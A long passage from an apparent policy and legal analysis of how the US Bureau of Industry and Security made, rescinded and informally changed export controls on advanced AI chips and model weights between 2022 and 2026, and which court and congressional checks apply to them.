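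The first reason explains well why the limit was not lower. The second is harder to assess because BIS named help with chemical, biological and cyber weapons as dangers but described no tests and did not explain why the risk would become serious at 10^26 instead of, say, three times that amount. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had used the same number to decide which developers had to report to the government. BIS cited the order for its definition of model weights but did not say whether it had also taken the number from it. A threshold that works for requiring a report may be too low or too high for a presumption against exports.

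BIS left open-weight models out of the control. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks for now. It also wanted to exempt any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because a thief would have no reason to steal it.

The legal text did not quite match the preamble, which described an exemption for closed models less capable than the best open one. The text exempted a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than were needed to train a model as capable as the best open one. On January 20, 2025, a week after BIS released the rule, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which rivaled leading closed models on several mathematics and coding tests although DeepSeek had used far fewer than 10^26 operations. A less capable closed model trained with 2 ×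 10^26 operations would have been exempt under the preamble's description. It would have stayed controlled under the legal text, because R1 had shown that a developer could reach that level with much less computing.

The rule had other drafting problems like those commenters had caught in 2022. BIS said in the preamble that it would apply a presumption of denial "to every license application" for model weights, but on the next page it promised a presumption of approval for the partner countries. The legal text applied the presumption of denial only to companies based outside those countries and set no review policy for companies based in them. The rule was also unclear about which chips counted toward a country's quota. The preamble counted exports from January 13, 2025, but the legal text counted only chips that BIS had licensed, and exporters did not yet need a license for many of the countries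 with quotas. A company that shipped chips to Poland in March 2025 could not be sure whether they counted.

### Why BIS did not propose the rule first

BIS wrote that it had spent the past year studying the subject with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. It named no company or foreign government it had consulted. It cited section 1762 to justify issuing the rule without first proposing it. As with the later H200 rule, it prepared no analysis of the effects on small businesses. In the preamble, BIS estimated that the rule would produce 800 additional filings, but it did not estimate lost sales. It had expected twice as many new license applications from its October 2022 controls, even though those applied mainly to China.

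The usual arguments for acting without notice were weak here. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken a year to prepare the rule, then gave companies four months before most of the requirements applied. It explained that export control law calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and that the delay would let people comment before they had to comply. BIS (2025) also announced an online public briefing for January 15. It could have offered the same briefing and the same four months for comment on a proposed rule.

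The main practical difference was that an interim final rule would bind companies on May 15 if the next administration did nothing, whereas a proposed rule would bind nobody until the new officials finished it. BIS did not give this as a reason, but it is probably the best explanation for the rule's form and timing, since the agency's two proposals from 2024 were still unfinished.

The risk of stockpiling partly supports BIS's choice. If shipments counted against a country's quota from January 13, as the preamble said, buyers could gain little by placing large orders before May. A proposed rule would have protected the quotas less reliably, because buyers could have questioned whether a later final rule could count chips they had already received.

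### Objections from industry and other governments

Chip companies criticized both the rule and the way BIS made it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) lists Nvidia among the companies that opposed the rule when it came out. In a statement on the day of the release, Nvidia said officials had drafted the rule in secret and without proper legislative review. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the administration had rushed out a major change days before a presidential transition, without meaningful industry input. Under section 1762, neither complaint could have supported a lawsuit over the missing comment period.

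Cloud companies were concerned about their foreign customers. Oracle criticized the plan before its release and warned that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. In February 2025, Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the quotas but keep the security standards, arguing that countries in the middle tier would look for other suppliers if they could not count on American chips. A comment period is supposed to produce specific suggestions like this one, which separates the rule's protections for chips from its limits on their number.

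Some companies opposed the rule, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported it and wanted part of it to be stricter. It recommended lowering the amount of computing power that buyers in the middle tier could import without a license, because smugglers could split a large purchase into several small ones.

The European Commission objected on the day of the release that the rule would restrict some EU members and not others. It said that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Allies and AI companies complained more broadly that the rule could make the United States less competitive and slow innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*.

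The officials responsible for the rule argued nearly the opposite about competitiveness. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned against moving this technology offshore and said it was essential for the world's AI to run on "American rails". It also said the rule would simplify licensing for both large and small orders. On speed, officials told reporters that the American lead over China might be as short as six months and that rivals could reduce it by stockpiling chips. They added that the long comment period would let the next administration make changes.

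Much of this dispute was about whether countries that reached their quotas could buy enough good chips from China instead. If they could, the quotas would mainly have reduced American companies' sales. Otherwise, the quotas would have kept large AI clusters in the United States and partner countries, as officials intended. BIS did not discuss China's ability to supply other countries in the preamble, although any estimate of whether the rule would work must have depended on it. Chip makers had reasons to exaggerate the threat from Chinese competitors, so their comments would not have settled the question, but BIS would have had to answer them under ordinary notice and comment.

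Officials' last two points are also difficult to reconcile. They said the situation was too urgent for a proposed rule, but also that a new administration would have time to read the comments and revise the rule before companies had to comply. The comment period closed on the compliance date, so the new officials could have done this only by postponing compliance or changing the rule before they had received all the comments.

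### The May 2025 announcement

BIS announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, two days before the comment period closed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, including the requirements due to start on May 15. BIS promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and, later, a replacement. The same day, it also issued guidance on Chinese chips and on diversion.

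BIS explained the rescission in a few sentences of a press release. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Companies and allies had made similar objections since January, so BIS had evidently heard its critics, but it did not refer to the comments it had received. The BIS docket held 67 comments in mid-May, compared with 43 on the October 2022 rule. Those filed in the last two days of the comment period came after the agency had said it would abandon the rule.

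The APA treats repealing a rule as rulemaking, so an agency without an exemption would normally have to propose the repeal, take comments and explain why its earlier reasons no longer held. Section 1762 removes those steps for repeals as well as for new controls. Companies that had welcomed the rule or spent money preparing for it therefore had no right to be consulted in May, just as its opponents had none in January.

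The exemption also allowed BIS to remove the rule in May 2025 with a short notice that took effect immediately, so procedure does not explain why the formal rescission took so long. It seems more likely that the delay occurred because officials had not decided what would replace the rule. Morrison Foerster's November 2026 alert describes the promised replacement as a regime "the contours of which were not fully established".

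### Eighteen months on the books

Until November 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still required a license to send an advanced AI chip to Canada or Poland. BIS had told its staff not to enforce the requirement but had not changed the regulations, so an exporter that shipped without a license or a valid license exception was relying on a press release. A cautious company might have worried that a later administration would take a different view of those shipments. The risk was probably small, since the government would have struggled to justify punishing companies for following its own public statement.

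A more difficult problem was that the rule had absorbed older controls. Before January 2025, one paragraph of the regulations required a license to send advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced that list of countries with a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, and kept the list only for the less powerful chips in 3A090.b.

If BIS had ignored the new text completely, it would have undermined its own license requirement for sending H100s to China. It continued to require licenses for China, and in its January 2026 rule on the H200 it assumed that exporters needed them. Companies had to treat the same sentence as binding for a shipment to Shanghai but not for one to Warsaw. Most could probably guess what BIS wanted in those two cases, but it was harder to guess for provisions that restated or strengthened earlier BIS guidance.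 Morrison Foerster reports a "lack of clarity" about whether these were still valid.

The provisions that helped companies were uncertain too. The rule had created License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which let private companies outside embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them. BIS had added it to protect supply chains from the worldwide license requirement. A manufacturer that wanted to use the exception after May 2025 had to decide whether BIS's announcement had ended it along with the quotas.

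BIS signaled that a formal notice was coming by retitling the AI Diffusion Rule's entry in the government's regulatory agenda "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". But it eventually rescinded the rule in a different rulemaking, the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

### What BIS removed and kept in November 2026

The rescission took effect with the rest of the new rule on November 19, 2026. BIS removed the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. The investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) also lists the country quotas, the license exceptions for partner countries and small orders, and the validated data center program among the deleted provisions. Exporters again need a license to ship advanced chips to the older groups of risky countries, and now to five more that BIS added in the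 same rule.

The Trump administration rejected the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas, but BIS kept two parts of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. These are the manufacturing exception and the provision that extends US authority over foreign-made advanced chips to every destination. Before 2025, that authority depended largely on whether the chips were bound for a country of concern. The wider authority had made the quotas possible. It also lets BIS add a license requirement for another country, such as Brazil, and have it apply at once to chips made in Taiwan.

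BIS said much less about ending the rule than about creating it. The January 2025 preamble runs to about 13 pages and, despite gaps, explains why officials thought that large clusters and advanced models were dangerous in the wrong hands. In the summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that the new rule formalized the May 2025 decision. The AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced mainly because, two days before most of it applied, BIS ordered its staff not to enforce it. BIS's press release about the November rule does not mention the rescission.

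In January 2025, BIS justified the rule on security grounds and gave little attention to what it would cost companies. In May, it justified rescinding the rule by citing harm to business and diplomacy, and did not respond to the security case. Both sets of reasons could be right, since a real danger does not justify every measure against it. The new officials could have accepted the warning about model weights and still concluded that 10^26 was a poor threshold, or that a license requirement was the wrong tool.

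In 2025, BIS said that experts from across the government agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations would make dangerous activities significantly easier. Officials could also have decided that this warning was mistaken, which would matter well beyond export controls. AI developers can't tell from the May announcement or the summary of the November rule whether the government still holds that view.

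## Controls changed by letter, guidance and trade deal

BIS can change export controls without changing the regulations, as it did in May 2025 when it told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Since 2022 it has restricted some chips by writing privately to the companies that design them, and in 2025 it issued guidance warning companies worldwide against Huawei's AI chips. The Trump administration has also relaxed controls on China during trade negotiations, and BIS has published little about the terms. These methods all give the public less to read and less chance to respond than an interim final rule does.

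### Letters to individual companies

An is-informed letter tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports, even if the published rules would let it ship without one. BIS's authority to send these letters comes from the end-use provisions of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under section 744.21, for example, BIS can require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach military users in China and certain other countries. It can notify one company or announce the requirement in the Federal Register. An individual notice must come from a deputy assistant secretary of Commerce or someone acting at that official's direction. If the notice is oral, a signed letter must follow within two working days.

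BIS does not publish these letters. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) wrote that BIS rarely used them, and cited Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission for the August 2022 letter. Listed companies must tell investors about events that could materially affect their business, so the letters have become public more through securities law than through export law. A private company, or a large one with few sales at stake, might never disclose a letter.

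The government told Nvidia on August 26, 2022 that it needed a license, effective immediately, to send the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million, Prevent Completion of H100*. Nvidia disclosed this to investors five days later. It had issued a sales forecast two days before the notice, and Converge Digest reports that about $400 million of that forecast was Chinese sales that might now need licenses.

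AMD received a requirement similar to Nvidia's (McGregor, 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales will restrict China's*). AMD said the requirement covered its MI250 chip and that it did not expect a material effect on its business.

Nvidia had warned that the restriction might delay the H100 and force it to move some operations out of China. By September 1, the government had authorized the exports Nvidia needed to finish developing the chip and had given it a year to keep filling orders through its Hong Kong facility. Nvidia got these changes within a week, while companies that commented on the October 2022 rule waited about a year for theirs. Nvidia's customers and competitors, and researchers who might have wanted a stricter limit, had no part in its exchange with the government.

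The H20 letter was far more expensive. Officials told Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that it needed a license to send the chip to China, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this the next day and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. It eventually took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. NVIDIA (2025) also reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion.

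The restriction extended to AMD's MI308, according to Fortune (2025), and AMD expected charges of up to about $800 million.

Nvidia said officials were worried that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Outsiders had evidence on this. A group quoted in the Fidelity story argued that Tencent was running H20s at a site where it trained a large model, and that this probably violated the existing limits on chips for supercomputers. If so, part of the problem was that BIS had not enforced an existing rule. A new license requirement might still have been the better remedy, since it is easier to stop chips before they leave than to inspect a data center in China. Because BIS acted by letter, it did not have to weigh the two options in public.

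Six weeks after sending its letters in 2022, BIS made the limits public in a general rule. It published no comparable rule for the H20 before the government reversed its position in the summer of 2025.

### Guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and issued guidance on advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. The guidance named three Huawei products, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It relied on General Prohibition Ten, an existing part of the EAR that forbids people to deal in goods they know are connected to a violation of the regulations.

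BIS reasoned that Chinese designers had probably used US software or technology to develop these chips, or had them made on US equipment, so the chips fell under US jurisdiction even if they had never entered the United States. It concluded that someone had needed a license to make or transfer them and had probably not obtained one. On that reasoning, anyone who then bought, used or serviced the chips without BIS's permission risked violating General Prohibition Ten. BIS warned of penalties that included prison, but said it would not pursue people who obtained a chip only to test its capabilities.

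In its first press release, BIS said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with a milder statement that it was alerting industry to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models. A data center owner in the Middle East, for example, would have broken US law by using Ascend chips under the first version, but under the second had to judge how likely it was that a particular chip had an illegal history.

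The guidance itself still contained the three-step argument and the threat of penalties, so the practical pressure on buyers remained. China's Commerce Ministry acknowledged the new wording but still objected, and accused the United States of undermining trade talks the two countries had held in Geneva days earlier.

Even agencies that must take comments on new rules can publish interpretations of existing ones without doing so, and BIS could say that it had only explained an existing prohibition. Its suspicion about Huawei's chips was also reasonable, because Chinese chip factories depended heavily on American equipment. But most companies outside China had probably never thought of General Prohibition Ten as a reason to avoid a Chinese chip. For them the guidance worked much like a new rule, and BIS opened no docket where they could dispute its assumptions about how Huawei's chips were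 made.

### The H20 and H200 deals

The government reversed course on the H20 requirement after about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licenses, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. BIS also bargained with letters it had sent in May to Synopsys and Cadence, which make chip-design software, telling them they needed licenses for China. It withdrew those letters in early July as part of the same negotiations. BIS could act quickly because it had no published rule to amend.

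In August President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a possible model for other companies, according to Fortune (2025). But Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said later that month that the government had only expressed an "expectation" of payment and "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement". Nvidia warned investors that a request for part of its revenue could lead to litigation. The company had reason to want the terms in writing, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars fees for license applications.

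The arrangement produced almost no trade. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licenses by late August, but that the company recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended in July. Chinese regulators had questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In November, Kress said Nvidia had been unable to do meaningful business in China that quarter, according to Oninvest's *Nvidia reported record revenue and beat Wall Street expectations. AI stocks rose*.

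Trump announced the next change in a social media post in December 2025. He said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China and, as quoted by ArcaMax, that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". BIS added the new license policy to the regulations on January 15, 2026, in a final rule that took effect on publication. This made the H200 decision more public than the H20 one, since exporters could at least read the conditions. But BIS did not ask for comments after publishing the rule, although it had done so for its other main chip rules.

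In the preamble, BIS did not mention the president's post, the talks with China or the 25 percent payment. Two of the conditions help explain how the government could collect that payment. Under the Federal Register text, the new policy applies only to exports "from the United States", and a laboratory must test samples of the chips there before they leave. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States first, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff on arrival. A tariff on imports also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

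Testing also has a security purpose, since it confirms that an exporter is shipping what it described, so the conditions may have served both aims. The preamble gives only the security purpose, so a reader could not have objected to the payment in a comment even if BIS had invited comments on the published text.

BIS left practical questions about other conditions unanswered. An applicant must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for use in the United States, or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. It is hard to see how a chip designer could be sure of either when demand exceeds supply. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Cloud companies and chip factories could have told BIS how to check these promises.

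Lawmakers had a chance to object at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing the day before the rule took effect. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

### What happened to the H200 sales

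In the first half of 2026, the Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 sales. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were negligible in July, despite a growing number of licensed buyers. China began to let in limited numbers in August, when James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries. Most of the chips each company could buy under its US license had to stay outside mainland China.

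Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped shipping them. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on November 17 that Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The same story, from Reuters, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

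Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion, five times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the estimate is too high.

Two days after Kress spoke, Mast released license records that BIS would normally keep confidential. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. But according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their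 licenses.

The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026, and the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). BIS therefore began approving sales before the January rule changed the published policy. This was legal, because a presumption of denial does not forbid approval, and the earliest licenses may have been for weaker chips such as the H20. Still, an exporter relying on the regulations in December would have thought its chances of approval were poor.

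It is also unclear how closely BIS examined the applications. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, an article in The Information, cites three anonymous sources who said the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. That push could simply reflect a backlog, but the published rule let officials decide how demanding "case-by-case review" would be.

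### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

BIS bargained more openly over its Affiliates Rule, though it did not say so in the rule's own documents. Before the rule, an exporter generally had to check only whether a Chinese customer was itself on the Entity List, so a listed company could buy restricted goods through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 30, 2025, BIS published an interim final rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, directly or through other companies. For example, if two listed companies each owned 25 percent of a chip distributor, an exporter would need a license to supply it.

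Comments were due on October 29. The next day, Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed on a trade truce. The White House listed a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule among the American commitments, and China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths.

BIS carried out its side of the truce on November 10. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, BIS said only that during the suspension it would "continue to evaluate U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" related to the affiliates. It did not mention China, the truce or rare earths. BIS estimated that companies would file 245 fewer license applications over the year. It set the restrictions to return automatically on November 10, 2026.

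The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no reason for the second stay. It filed the notice on November 5, 2026, four days before the first stay was due to end, and moved the end date to January 10, 2027. The notice did not include any findings from the year of evaluation.

The new date came from the trade talks. Bessent had announced on September 23 that the truce would continue until January 10 (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked BIS's extension to the truce. China extended its own measures on November 9 (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, listed the affiliates suspension among Washington's matching steps.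 That article gave more information about the reason for the stay than the Federal Register did.

The government may have made a good trade. American factories need Chinese rare earths, and ECRA allows export controls to serve foreign policy as well as security. BIS may have stayed silent because it did not want to describe a security rule as a concession, since it might have to defend the same rule as necessary if the truce ends. Diplomatic secrecy would not explain the silence, because the White House had announced the commitment.

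### How the methods compare

The table sets these methods beside the interim final rule, using the November 2026 rule on remote access as the example.

| Method and example | What the public can read | When | Reasons given | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule: remote access, 2026 | Legal text and preamble | Four days before it took effect | General reasons, little on the numbers | Anyone, but after it takes effect |
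| Final rule without comment: H200, 2026 | Legal text and preamble | By the day it took effect | Security and US leadership; no mention of the payment | No comment period |
| Stay of a rule: Affiliates Rule, 2025 and 2026 | A short notice | Four days ahead in 2026 | One sentence, then none | No comment period; earlier comments set aside |
| Guidance: Ascend chips, 2025 | A document on BIS's website | On the day of issue | A legal argument | No comment period |
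| Is-informed letter: Nvidia, 2022 and 2025 | The company's own summary | Five or six days after the first notice | A sentence relayed by the company | The recipient, in private |
| Revenue share: H20, 2025 | Remarks by officials and companies | After the negotiations | Whatever officials chose to say | The companies and governments involved |

BIS has used its less public methods for major decisions. The H20 letter cost Nvidia billions of dollars, and the guidance on Ascend chips applied to users worldwide. The choice of method seems to depend less on a decision's importance than on how quickly officials want to act and how easily they want to be able to reverse course. Letters make sense for an urgent threat that involves one or two suppliers, and in 2022 BIS soon replaced them with a public rule. A letter or an unwritten arrangement is harder to justify when it stays in place for months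 while the affected companies explain it to the public.

Private talks also favor parties with something to offer. China's government got the Affiliates Rule suspended within six weeks of its publication, while BIS has not yet considered the public's comments on the rule.

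## What courts, Congress and the White House can check

Section 1762 exempts export controls from both public comment and court review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A company that thinks BIS chose a chip threshold arbitrarily therefore ordinarily cannot challenge it in court. Courts can still stop BIS from violating the Constitution or a clear command in a statute, and Congress and the rest of the executive branch can also intervene. Most of these checks concern whether a rule is legal or politically acceptable, not whether its threshold makes technical sense.

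| Check | What it examines | What it can do to a chip threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit outside the APA | Whether BIS broke the Constitution or a clear statutory command | Block it, but only on those grounds |
| Advance notice to two committees | The government's stated intent and rationale | Nothing directly |
| Congressional Review Act | Whatever lawmakers choose, mostly politics | Cancel the rule, if the president signs or Congress overrides a veto |
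| Hearings and document requests | Politics, and sometimes technical evidence | Put pressure on BIS |
| Limits written into law | Congress's own judgment | Replace it |
| White House review | Costs, alternatives and other agencies' objections | Delay or change it before release |
| Interagency license review | A particular buyer and shipment | Nothing; officials take the threshold as given |
| Industry advisory committees | Technical basis | Recommend a change |
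| GAO and inspector general audits | Management, and technical basis if auditors choose | Recommend a change |

### Lawsuits that section 1762 leaves open

In an ordinary APA case, a judge could set aside the January 2026 limit of 21,000 TPP if BIS had no reasonable explanation for it. Section 1762 leaves challengers a much narrower claim, that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers.

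The main case on export controls is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the US government says China subjects Uyghurs and other minorities to forced labor. The Commerce Department added Changji and ten other companies to the Entity List in July 2020. Changji denied using forced labor and sued. It argued that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) allowed listings only for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, not for human rights abuses.

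The court held that a company in this position must show three things:

1. Any bar on court review is implied, not stated outright in the statute.
2. The company has no other procedure for getting its claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

Changji failed on the third point. ECRA includes protecting human rights among the goals of export controls, and it lets the Commerce Department take any other action that is necessary to carry out the act and not prohibited by law. The court found no clear ban on listing companies for human rights abuses. It added that judges owe the government extra deference on foreign affairs and national security.

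The court's view of evidence matters more for chip thresholds. BIS's own regulations require "specific and articulable facts" before it lists a company, and Changji said the department had given none. The court doubted that breaking a regulation could ever support an *ultra vires* claim, and wrote that such claims in any case give judges "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation". An exporter who showed that BIS had no calculation behind the 21,000 limit would therefore still lose, because ECRA lets the department decide which items to control and does not require it to publish a calculation.

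Changji had asked for a more lenient test because section 1762 removes only APA review, not every kind of lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit (2022) had rejected that argument eleven days earlier in a case brought by FedEx, which objected that Commerce could penalize it for carrying restricted goods even if it didn't know what was in the packages. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court also stressed that *ultra vires* claims should rarely succeed.

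The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, may help challengers a little. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, writes that BIS relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security" to add companies to the Entity List, and that the term's scope keeps growing without clear justification. But *Loper Bright* rests on the APA's judicial review provisions, and section 1762 exempts export controls from them. A court could follow *Loper Bright* when interpreting ECRA and still refuse to review BIS's reasons for choosing a particular number.

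#### The 3D-printed gun case

The Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) went further than the Washington court. In 2018 the State Department proposed to give up control of computer files for 3D-printed guns, and BIS proposed to take them over. Both agencies invited comments, and many people warned that the change would let anyone post the files online. In response, BIS added a provision to its final rule in January 2020 to keep controlling files on the internet.

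Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued. A trial judge blocked the State Department's rule, partly because the public had never seen BIS's new provision. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision 2–1 and ordered the judge to dismiss the case. It reasoned that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, that the APA gives that consent for most challenges to agencies, and that section 1762 withdraws it for export controls. The rules were therefore "in effect, judicially unreviewable".

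The dissenting judge objected that the ruling let the new system "escape appropriate oversight". He would have kept the order against the State Department's rule, which he thought a court could review separately.

The ruling means that a voluntary comment period gives the public no enforceable rights. BIS could propose a chip threshold of 10,000, take comments on it and then issue a threshold of 3,000, and nobody could use the APA to challenge the change. But the states had relied on the APA, so the court did not have to rule on claims that officials violated the Constitution or a clear statutory ban. Under *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), courts can generally hear such claims against the officials themselves.

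#### Constitutional claims

Constitutional claims can succeed even when the government cites national security. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the Defense Department had labeled the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for public criticism, not because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A chip company could bring a similar claim if BIS restricted its products to punish it for speaking out, though the Anthropic case did not involve export controls.

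A general threshold is harder to challenge on due process grounds, because the Supreme Court has held since 1915 that people usually have no due process right to a hearing before the government makes a rule that applies to everyone in the same position. Free speech arguments have worked better against controls on software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A challenger might have made that argument against the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, but it would be far-fetched against a limit on a chip's processing speed.

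#### Secret evidence

If a case reaches a judge, the government can rely on evidence that the other side never sees. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) covers any action under the export regulations, including a rule or the denial of a license. When the bureau has based an action on classified information, it can show that information to the judge privately, without the challenger present. The regulation also states that it creates no right to court review.

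This procedure weakens the argument that courts should not review thresholds because defending them would expose intelligence. BIS could tell a judge in private what it knows about a Chinese weapons laboratory. But the regulation makes submitting this evidence optional, and under *Changji* the judge would have little reason to ask for it. The challenger would also have to rebut technical claims it had not read.

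#### Lawsuits up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have sued over the chip thresholds themselves. The law is unfavorable to challengers, and chip designers depend on BIS for licenses, so they have good reason to raise objections with the agency privately.

The closest case is a lawsuit that Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, filed in Washington in June 2026. It challenges a Commerce Department order that had led Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Legion said the restriction threatened its survival. An order to one developer raises different questions from a published threshold, but Legion faces the same obstacle if Commerce issued the order under ECRA.

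The government's 25 percent charge on H200 sales may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than any threshold. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that the charge violates ECRA's ban on license fees and that only Congress can impose a tax. A ban on fees is the kind of specific prohibition that *Changji* requires. The government would presumably answer that the charge is an import tariff, not a license fee. It is also unclear who would sue, since Nvidia and AMD want the licenses and other companies might struggle to show that the charge harms them.

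### What Congress hears in advance

Under section 1762(c) of ECRA, as printed in the U.S. Code, the president must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "with an explanation of the intent and rationale".

The provision entitles two committees to an explanation of a chip threshold before exporters see it. But it sets no minimum notice period, so a message the evening before release might satisfy it. It does not require the government to provide technical analysis or publish what it sends the committees, and it does not let them block the rule. A committee could use the notice to ask for the calculation behind the threshold, though this would depend on having staff who understand chips and a chair who wants to press the point.

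### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives lawmakers a faster way to cancel a rule. An agency must send each new rule to both houses and to GAO before the rule takes effect. For about 60 days, Congress can use special procedures to pass a resolution of disapproval that cannot be filibustered in the Senate. If the president signs the resolution, or Congress overrides a veto, the rule has no effect and the agency cannot issue one that is substantially the same. Section 1762 does not exempt BIS from this law.

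In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, asked GAO whether BIS should have submitted its announcement about abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) on May 12, 2026, one day short of a year after the announcement.

GAO found that the press release's order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, because it was final and applied to every exporter, but that the planned rescission was not yet one, because BIS still had to carry it out. The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO contrasted the order with a 2023 student loan policy, under which the government paused penalties for missed payments but borrowers still owed the money. BIS had gone further by treating the license requirements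 themselves as if they no longer existed. The department had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made the decision harder to describe as an internal matter.

The decision did not force BIS to do anything. The law firm Pillsbury read it to mean that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that companies had no valid excuse for not complying. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18, a step that the Senate usually treats as opening the period for a disapproval resolution. Such a resolution would have canceled the non-enforcement policy and restored the quotas in practice. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November, which made such a resolution largely pointless, although Congress could still disapprove the rescission.

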